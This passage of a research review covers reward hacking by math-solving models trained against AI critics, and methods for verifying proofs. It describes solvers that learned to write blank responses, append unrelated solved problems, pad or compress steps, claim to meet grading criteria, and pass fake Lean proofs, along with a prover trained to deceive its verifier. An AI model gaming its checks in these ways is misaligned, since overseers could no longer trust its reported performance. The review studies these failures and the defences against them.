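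The results for unrelated questions are unclear. According to the paper's discussion, Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch and Qwen mostly missed it, but the table shows a larger average drop in score for Qwen. A separate experiment searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. This worked well against a small Skywork PRM, but much less well against the two larger PRMs.

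The team then trained a solver with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

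The divergence between reward and accuracy is worrying because someone watching only the reward would have thought the solver had nearly mastered the problems. Low accuracy alone proves little, since a solver this small would struggle with AIME problems under any kind of training.

The solver wrote elaborate but flawed solutions when trained against the Skywork PRM, but against the Qwen PRM it ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains none of the wrong steps that PRM checks for.

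To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained solver's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

The other 57% may reflect better reasoning, but it could also include anything else that survives rewording, such as the length of a solution or the order of its steps. The team didn't report scores for reworded versions of the untrained solver's solutions, so rewording itself may have caused some of the drop. That effect is probably small, since rewording lowered scores by only 0.02 in the earlier test, though that test used a larger Skywork PRM.

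### Different rewards, different exploits

Two other projects found that solvers exploit gaps in the reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two PRMs built on the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, and the other learned only from a language model's estimates of where each solution first goes wrong.

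The PRM with human labels failed with all three solvers, in two cases within 50 rounds of training. The solvers ended up writing blank or nearly blank responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. With the unlabelled PRM, two solvers finished training without any sign of trouble, and the third collapsed more mildly, after about 100 rounds. When asked for the sum of the values of n with |2n − 7| = 3, the third solver correctly wrote that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3 but then stopped, and the PRM scored this unfinished response at 0.99.

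The researchers then trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised learning, using labels produced by the unlabelled PRM. The blank responses disappeared, and the solver instead packed its whole solution into one long step. This suggests the labels influence the type of exploit more than the training method does, although the team tested this with only one solver.

In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the critic wrote reasons for its verdicts, and the solver found three other exploits. In the first, the solver attempted the problem and then added an unrelated problem it could solve. The critic judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the main tests fell to nearly zero.

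The other two appeared when the reward included scores for individual steps. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the solver split simple operations into many small ones. It used 19 steps on a problem early in training and 39 on the same problem later. When the reward was divided by the number of steps, the solver put the whole solution into one step.

| Critic | Reward | What the solver learned to write |
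|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM | Score of the last step | Elaborate flawed solutions |
| Qwen PRM | Lowest step score | One empty opening sentence |
| PRM with human labels | Roughly the lowest step score | Blank or nearly blank responses |
| Unlabelled PRM | Roughly the lowest step score | A correct first step and nothing more (one solver of three) |
| ScalePRM critic | Final verdict, with no rules on format | An unrelated solved problem after the real one |
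| ScalePRM critic | Verdict plus share of correct steps | Many tiny steps |
| ScalePRM critic | Verdict plus step scores divided by the number of steps | One large step |

Every reward based on the lowest step score led the solver to write very short responses, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. If each step independently has a 90% chance of a good score, a five-step solution has a 59% chance of all five being good, so the solver is more likely to get a high reward by stopping after one step than by finishing.

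Training against a critic can still help. In ScalePRM, Rahman and colleagues required each solution to have exactly one marked answer with nothing after it, and based the reward on the critic's final verdict. The solver's average accuracy on six math tests rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a solver trained by checking final answers. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so the 3.5-point lead over that solver is uncertain, but the improvement over the starting point is large.

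Solvers can also improve before they collapse. With the smallest solver, Gadetsky and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 45.8% at the last checkpoint before the human-labelled PRM failed. Training on final answers gave 43.2%, and the unlabelled PRM gave 47.3%.

### Subtle errors or crude tricks?

Most of the documented exploits are crude, such as a blank response or an unrelated problem, which a person would notice at once. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another crude exploit, in which a solver fooled a small judge on grade-school problems by adding excessive brackets and HTML tags. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a solver trained to write formal proofs in Lean also learned to exploit loopholes in the surrounding checks, producing fake proofs that passed them. The team suppressed the cheating by writing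 a stricter program to inspect the proofs.

Crude exploits may dominate among reported cases partly because they are easy to detect. A solver that writes blank responses gets every answer wrong, so its accuracy collapses, but one that learned to reach right answers through bad reasoning would look like a success in the same experiment. ScalePRM's 47.4%, for example, is based only on final answers, so it can't show whether the reasoning improved.

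The elaborate solutions that Skywork rewarded are closer to the errors in earlier sections, but most of them also had wrong answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports something more like an unjustified claim. During training against a grader with a list of criteria, a solver's responses increasingly included claims that they met the criteria, and the grader could give them high scores even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. Scores fell when the researchers instructed the grader to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion. This exploit wasn't very subtle, since a search for key phrases was enough to find the suspect responses.

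An older experiment did produce errors that people found hard to spot. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained solvers against a small critic on grade-school math problems, in a set-up called a prover-verifier game. The reward encouraged a "helpful" solver to write correct solutions that the critic accepted, and a "sneaky" solver to write wrong ones that it accepted. The team retrained the critic between rounds, and it became harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solver's work more accurately and the sneaky solver's work less accurately. However, the sneaky solver was trained to deceive the critic, so this doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same errors.

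Solvers trained to write proofs should be the best place to look for errors that a critic misses, because a proof has no final answer that could reveal them. The results so far are fairly encouraging. *QED-Nano* trained a 4-billion-parameter solver against a language model that graded each proof from 0 to 7 using a detailed marking scheme. The solver's grades on two separate proof benchmarks rose along with its reward. These rising grades are limited evidence that the proofs were sound, because a benchmark grader that missed the same errors as the training grader could produce the same result.

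*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because human experts marked the final proofs. The researchers trained a solver against a critic that scores whole proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, then gave the solver 24 competition problems and a large amount of computing time. The experts judged its solutions to 20 of the problems complete, including 11 of the 12 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Each complete solution had passed 64 checks by the trained model. For the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

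This suggests that training against a critic doesn't inevitably fill proofs with hidden errors. But the experts marked only the highest-scoring proofs, and the paper doesn't report how often a flawed proof passed during training. Experts could test this directly by classifying the errors in accepted proofs from before and after training. If the selection effect carries over to training, the share of errors that the critic is bad at detecting should rise.

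### Scoring by the worst step

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards that follow each decision, so a solver trained with a PRM can raise its total reward by writing more steps. Four steps that score 0.8 each add up to 3.2, and adding four restatements with the same scores doubles the total to 6.4. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Xiong and colleagues proposed using the lowest score instead. The restatements then add nothing, because the lowest score is still 0.8.

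Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, provide evidence for part of this idea, although they edited solutions instead of training a solver. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems, made the final answers wrong and searched for other edits that raised the PRM's score. Their search kept the strongest edit of each kind so that one successful trick wouldn't dominate the results.

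When the Qwen PRM's score was the average over steps, 44 edits succeeded, and the largest gain was 0.294. When the score was that of the lowest-scoring step, one edit succeeded. On harder problems, 41 edits succeeded under the average, with a largest gain of 0.232, and 19 succeeded under the lowest-step rule, with a largest gain of 0.020. A second PRM was barely vulnerable under either rule, with a largest gain of 0.005.

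The successful edits worked by padding the solution with harmless steps. The padding didn't need to sound persuasive, since 47 edits succeeded with neutral padding in place of deceptive text. Scoring a solution by its lowest step score is a good defence against this, but it can't help if the PRM gives the wrong step a high score.

Training also brings back the problem of very short responses. Gadetsky and colleagues trained solvers using the method from Cheng and colleagues' *Stop Summation*, but those trained against the human-labelled PRM still collapsed. They cite that paper's conclusion that the method delays such failures but can't prevent them when a PRM provides the only reward.

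### Adding answer checks and audits

Cheng and colleagues recommend adding a reward for right final answers on some of the problems. This should discourage blank responses, which can't earn the reward. But Gadetsky and colleagues found that answer rewards on 10% of the data didn't reliably delay collapse. One run with the smallest solver collapsed earlier with answer rewards than without them.

One possible reason is that the solver could still earn a high reward for blank responses on the other 90%. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that a larger share, or more weight on the answer reward, might work better. Even then, answer checks can't help with theorems that have no final answer, and they reinforce bad reasoning whenever it leads to the right answer.

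Checking the accepted responses themselves is more direct. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked whether some or all of the accepted responses were correct, then adjusted training to make the known errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Accuracy was 2.2% without checks, 95.2% when they checked a quarter of the accepted responses, and 97.2% when they checked all of them.

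A quarter was probably enough because nearly all the errors came from copying the same misleading hint, so learning to avoid one helped with the rest. Errors in proofs vary much more. Experts would also have to check the proofs, which can take hours each, whereas a program could check the digits instantly.

Penalties that limit how training changes the solver require fewer resources. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that such penalties largely stopped the bracket exploit. But they use only the checker's own verdicts, and Moya and colleagues proved that no method restricted to those verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

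### Retraining the critic on new errors

A solver trained against a fixed critic has unlimited time to find the critic's weaknesses, but retraining the critic removes known weaknesses. After Shihab and Afrin retrained the Qwen PRM on successful edits, a new search succeeded on 2 to 4 of 54 new problems, down from 8. The worst remaining edit still raised the score by 0.177 to 0.212, compared with 0.333 before. Edits found by random search worked at least as well for retraining as those from the more elaborate search.

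Fixing most of a critic's weaknesses doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are small. In a simulation with 576 types of edit, the researchers repaired 96% of them, but the worst remaining one was still 62% as strong as the worst at the start. A solver in training could find that weakness and use it repeatedly.

Shao and colleagues retrained their critic as the solver improved, because better proofs contain errors that are harder to find. They eventually automated the labelling:

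1. The critic analyses each new proof several times.
2. A second model, the meta-verifier, checks every analysis that reports a fault. It does this several times and goes by the majority.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown out.

This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. It works best for errors that the critic catches some of the time. If the critic misses a type B error 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, at least one of eight analyses will catch it 98% of the time. But if the critic always misses an error, the proof gets full marks and goes into the training data as an example of sound reasoning. Retraining could therefore reinforce the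 critic's tendency to miss such errors.

The paper doesn't include a comparison with a critic that was never retrained, so it's unclear how much this procedure contributed to the results.

### Checking the critic's objections

Shao and colleagues introduced the meta-verifier to solve a different problem. The critic's reward originally depended on how close its score was to the experts' score. If a proof deserved 0, the critic could invent a fault, score the proof 0 and get the full reward. The team therefore multiplied this reward by the meta-verifier's rating of the critic's reasons, so that the critic could no longer get the full reward by inventing faults.

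The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores didn't change. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, and they were also part of the critic's reward, so some of the improvement could come from the critic learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly. Better analyses make a critic more useful to someone who has to find the faulty step, but the unchanged accuracy suggests that they didn't help the critic catch more errors.

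The solver has to assess its own proof too. When the team first asked a solver to write a proof and analyse it in one go, it tended to say that the proof was correct even when the critic could easily find flaws. They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment. For a correctly formatted response, the reward is

0.76 × (critic's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons).

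"Accuracy" here means agreement with the critic's score. Suppose the reasons get full marks whenever the solver agrees with the critic:

| Proof | Critic's score | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the critic notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, and the critic notices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the critic misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The solver receives a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding one that the critic finds, and the highest reward for fixing the fault before finishing. But a flawed proof that gets past both the critic and the meta-verifier receives the same reward as a sound one.

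## Which checking procedures recover missed errors?

The procedure with the strongest results so far has one model list possible errors in a proof and another judge each error separately. In OSVerify, this increased the share of flawed proofs that were rejected by 3 to 32 percentage points, under the same limit on how many valid proofs could be wrongly rejected. Running an ordinary critic several times also recovers some errors, but it adds false alarms, and further runs soon stop helping. Checking a proof in parts works best when each part comes with everything it relies on.

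### Running the critic again

In pessimistic voting, a critic checks the same proof several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it. Suppose a critic catches a certain error in 40% of its runs and wrongly rejects a certain valid proof in 5%. If the runs are independent, nine of them give these results:

| Rule | Chance of catching the error | Chance of rejecting the valid proof |
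|---|---|---|
| One run | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of nine runs | 27% | almost 0% |
| Pessimistic voting over nine runs | 99% | 37% |

When most runs miss an error, majority voting overrules any that catch it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) compared majority voting with pessimistic voting, which rejects a proof if any run reports an error, on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Adding runs kept improving the critic's performance under pessimistic voting but barely changed it under majority voting.

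Real runs are far from independent, though. On 94 held-out proofs in AdvancedMathBench, the grader that Kong and colleagues trained rejected 77.0% of flawed proofs in a single pass and 85.0% with pessimistic voting over eight passes. If each pass had independently missed 23% of the flawed proofs, all eight would have missed only 0.23⁸ of them, or about 8 in a million, rather than 15%. So about two thirds of the flawed proofs missed in a single pass were accepted in all eight.

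The same lack of independence limited false alarms. The acceptance rate on valid proofs fell from 81.4% to 79.4%, whereas eight independent passes would have lowered it to 19%.

False alarms can be much more common than this. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, which introduces OSVerify, tested pessimistic voting with 16 runs each of GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On Putnam problems and on research-level proofs, both models rejected more than 10% of valid proofs. But on Hard2Verify, GPT-5 mini rejected 83% of flawed solutions and no valid ones.

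A less strict rule rejects a proof only when the share of runs that report an error exceeds a threshold. Adding runs eventually stops helping here too. With gpt-oss-120b on the Putnam problems, and a threshold that rejected at most 5% of valid proofs, the rule rejected 41.4% of flawed proofs with 16 runs and 39.7% with 64.

Some apparent false alarms point to real errors that human markers missed. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 50 cases in which GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Pro had rejected a proof labelled valid. The critic had found a critical error in 27 cases and a minor one in 15, and its objection was baseless in only 8. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The researchers judged their own method's objections, so an independent review might have been less favourable.

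### Checking a proof in parts

Huang, Tang and colleagues got better results by having the critic look more closely on each round. It first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, this raised GPT-5 mini's rejection rate on flawed proofs from about 66% to 82%. Its acceptance rate on valid proofs fell from 92% to 85%. (The 66% follows from the reported balanced F1.)

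Halving a proof can separate a step from the facts it needs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead divides the proof according to its logic:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The graph that shows which modules rely on which must have no loops.
2. The model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences.
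3. It checks each module separately, taking for granted the conclusions of the modules it relies on.
4. A further call, the calibrator, decides which objections count against the original proof.
5. The whole procedure runs several times, with pessimistic voting.

In one olympiad solution, the solver showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d, but later treated this as proof that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. A rewrite of the solution put the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the critic detected the difference.

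On Hard2Verify, the researchers compared Pseudo-Formalization with an ordinary step-level critic, using GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs for both. Each caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer valid steps.

Pseudo-Formalization also caught more errors in research papers than the ordinary critic did. The team collected 100 papers whose authors had later posted corrections, with 109 known errors in total. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of those objections may be correct, since authors don't always find or disclose every mistake. On the other hand, a critic got credit for naming the right lemma even if its reason was wrong.

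A smaller test also checked the reasons the critics gave for their objections. It used 16 proofs from First Proof's second set of research problems, and mathematicians had found 24 errors in these proofs. With GPT-5.5, one run of Pseudo-Formalization caught 66% of the errors and one run of the ordinary critic caught 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of each method's objections were correct. More runs raised Pseudo-Formalization's share to 71% but hardly helped the ordinary critic, another sign that repeated runs tend to miss the same errors.

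The researchers removed parts of the method to see what mattered:

- When a critic checked each original step in a separate call, with the full solution in view, it flagged fewer valid steps but missed more wrong ones. It needed about 56 calls per solution to catch as many as the ordinary critic caught in one.
- Without the calibrator's judgement, the method did worse than the ordinary critic.
- When a single call judged the whole rewritten proof, the method still beat the ordinary critic.

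Making more calls therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Much of it seems to come from stating each premise and from filtering out bad objections.

The rewriting model could also repair the proof by mistake. Given "this product is clearly divisible by 6", it could supply the missing argument, and the critic would then check a better proof than the solver wrote. The instructions forbid such repairs, and the comparison in step 2 should catch them. Results were only slightly worse without that comparison, so unfaithful rewrites were probably uncommon on Hard2Verify.

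### Making the critic justify every step

A critic usually accepts a step unless it finds something wrong. The verifier in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) does the reverse. It has to expand each step into a detailed derivation and sort what it uses into three groups:

- statements from the proof itself
- outside results, which need a proof or a precise source
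- trivial background facts

A step that the verifier can't expand stays open. To call a step flawed, the verifier must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, then recheck that objection. It accepts the proof only when it has verified every step, and rejects it after five rounds without progress.

The test used 21 proofs from First Proof, and each checker judged them three times. The numbers below are averages:

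| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Strict verifier, also built on Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 |

The strict verifier missed none of the ten flawed proofs, but with so few proofs its true miss rate could be as high as about 31%. It rejected three valid proofs because they rely on conventions that experts leave unstated. One of these proofs concerns a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group. Specialists in that area assume such groups are linear, meaning their elements can be written as matrices, but the general definition doesn't require this. The other two divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix whose stated properties allow zeros there.

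The evidence for the paper's claim that the strict rules are indispensable is weak. The sentence-by-sentence critic had no such rules and also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a single prompt to find any flaws or significant gaps, but its training data may have included discussions of these problems, since First Proof is public.

### Separating search from judgement

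OSVerify (October 2026) starts from the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. It works in four stages:

1. A model splits the proof in two, then splits each half again unless it is already short. With the whole proof and the halves, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. A proposer examines each piece, with the full proof in view, and lists possible errors.
3. A validator reads the problem, the proof and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times.
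4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. If this reaches a threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

The proposer can afford to be suspicious because the validator filters its objections. The validator's question about seriousness is similar to SnapJudge's severity scale.

OSVerify is meant for cases where models write many proofs and experts have time to read only a few. Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, R the rejection rate on flawed proofs and A the acceptance rate on valid ones. The number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one they find is

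1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (pA).

Suppose 2% of the proofs are valid and the critic loses 5% of those, so A is 95%:

| Flawed proofs rejected | Expert reviews per valid proof |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 95% | 4 |

Wrongly rejecting more valid proofs hardly changes the experts' workload. If A fell to 80% in the middle row, they would read 13 proofs per valid one instead of 11. But they would never see a fifth of the valid proofs, which may be the discoveries they hoped for. The researchers therefore limit the share of valid proofs lost and then reject as many flawed ones as possible.

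They compared OSVerify with threshold voting over 16 runs, and deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a critic's own ability. These are the rejection rates on flawed proofs when each method could lose at most 5% of valid ones:

| Test | Model | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
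| Hard2Verify | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Putnam problems | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| First Proof | GPT-5 mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

Each test has only 35 to 50 valid proofs, so a method can wrongly reject only one or two under the 5% limit. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test proofs, which inflates both methods' results. In a fairer check, they set the threshold for gpt-oss-120b using 100 other Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no proofs, because the threshold needed to protect valid proofs was higher than any possible score.

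OSVerify used roughly 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, but extra computation alone doesn't explain its advantage. On Putnam solutions, with about 128,000 tokens each and the same 5% limit, it could reject 86.2% of flawed proofs, compared with 41.4% for voting.

When Pseudo-Formalization searched for errors and OSVerify's validator judged them, the combination rejected 92.6% of flawed Hard2Verify solutions without rejecting any valid ones.

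While preparing the tests, the researchers rechecked Hard2Verify's labels and found that 5 of its 42 "valid" solutions were flawed. One contains a circular equivalence, one relies on a theorem that doesn't exist, one omits half of the proof, and one treats an upper bound as an exact value. The fifth divides a rectangle into smaller ones and depends on the false claim that every interior cut runs all the way across. A square with one rectangle on top and two smaller squares below is a counterexample, because the cut between the small squares stops halfway. In the original Hard2Verify results, GPT-5 rejected six of the 42 solutions, which may include some of these five.

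The team then used stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a major problem. OSVerify found mathematical mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision. The paper doesn't report how many objections the experts dismissed or how many errors OSVerify missed, so readers can't calculate either error rate from these reviews.

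OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier draft of a separate paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. Human readers had missed it, as had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Kong and colleagues trained their grader with the same scores they used to test critics, to encourage sound explanations. A model assigns these scores by comparing each explanation with the experts' notes, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

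This raised the grader's rejection rate on flawed proofs by about 5 points compared with rewarding verdicts alone, and barely changed its acceptance rate on valid proofs (see the earlier table of training stages). The improvement amounts to at most four or five of the 94 held-out proofs, so it needs confirmation on a larger test.

In DeepSeekMath-V2, rewarding the critic for better reasons did not change the accuracy of its scores. The difference may arise because DeepSeek's meta-verifier checked whether the reported faults were real, which mainly discourages invented ones. Expert notes also identify errors that the critic overlooked, so comparing the critic's explanations with these notes rewards it for finding those errors.

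OSVerify's training has a similar limit. It teaches the validator to tell substantial errors from minor or nonexistent ones, which helped greatly on the Putnam problems but not on Hard2Verify. There, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly everything useful that the proposer found, so improving the results further would require a better search for errors.

### Should a different model check the proof?

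The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to use a different model to check the reasoning. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and checks proofs for open research problems. In the earliest attempts, the same model wrote and checked each proof in separate calls, and it often overlooked subtle flaws in its own work. The paper gives no figures for this and no comparison with a different checker, so the model might have missed the same flaws in proofs it hadn't written.

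Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such bias in the QEDBench regression described earlier. The largest effect, for Gemini, was tiny. Gemini 3.0 Pro was both a solver and a grader, whereas the GPT and Claude graders judged proofs by other models in their families.

The two findings may be compatible. A regression on average scores measures whether graders favour their own model family. It can't detect a flaw that every grader overlooks, and switching to a different model wouldn't catch that flaw either. The 26 proofs that all four commercial models mislabelled in LeanPRM-Bench may include some such flaws.

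The checking procedure may matter more than the choice of model. In QED's later version, GPT-5.5 wrote 214 proof attempts, and separate calls to GPT-5.5 checked them without seeing how the solver had arrived at them. The checks came in two stages:

- **Structure:** The verifier compares the theorem with the original problem word by word, looks up every citation, and checks that the parts of the proof cover the whole claim and contain no loops.
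- **Detail:** If the structure passes, the verifier checks the argument step by step.

The solver also had to mark its hardest original steps and write them out in full, so that words like "clearly" couldn't replace the reasoning.

The verifier accepted 17 of the 214 attempts, and experts confirmed all 17. This is encouraging, but the accepted proofs probably cover only a few problems, since QED fully solved just five of its 18 projects. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected attempts were valid, so the verifier may have avoided accepting wrong proofs partly by being very strict.

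### Matching procedures to errors

None of these tests gives a catch rate for each type of error, so most of the matches below between procedures and error types are inferred from how the procedures work.

| Error | Procedure that should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified claim | Requiring a derivation or source for every step | The strict verifier rejected a First Proof attempt, built on false specialist claims, that the three simpler checkers accepted |
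| Circular argument | Requiring a dependency graph without loops | No separate results |
| Missing case | Comparing the whole proof with the original problem | No separate results |
| Calculation that looks right | Redoing the calculation, with code if it is long | Better final answers, but no catch rate for miscalculations alone |
| Bad reasoning with a correct answer | Judging whether the argument survives each proposed error | No separate results |

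When loops are banned, the rewriting model can't reproduce a circular argument. It must either leave a claim unsupported, which the critic can flag, or change the argument, which should show up when the rewrite is compared with the original.

Splitting a proof can make missing cases harder to judge, since a case that seems to be missing from one half may appear in the other. OSVerify's proposer therefore flags a solution as incomplete only when examining the whole proof. Modules may help at the end of a proof, where its parts are combined. If the proof about n³ − n covers only n = 3k and n = 3k + 1, its final module has to derive a claim about every integer from those two cases, and the absence of n = 3k + 2 is visible in a few lines.

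OSVerify's First Proof results are weak evidence of how well it catches unjustified claims. For that test, the validator is instructed to treat a gap as minor if the solver states the claim and outlines a plausible route to it, even when the missing argument is difficult. On Hard2Verify, the same gap would count as substantial.

The missing catch rates may not be hard to obtain. OSVerify's proposer already labels each suspected error with a type, such as circular reasoning or a missing case. If experts classified the known errors in the test proofs the same way, researchers could count how many of each type the system caught.
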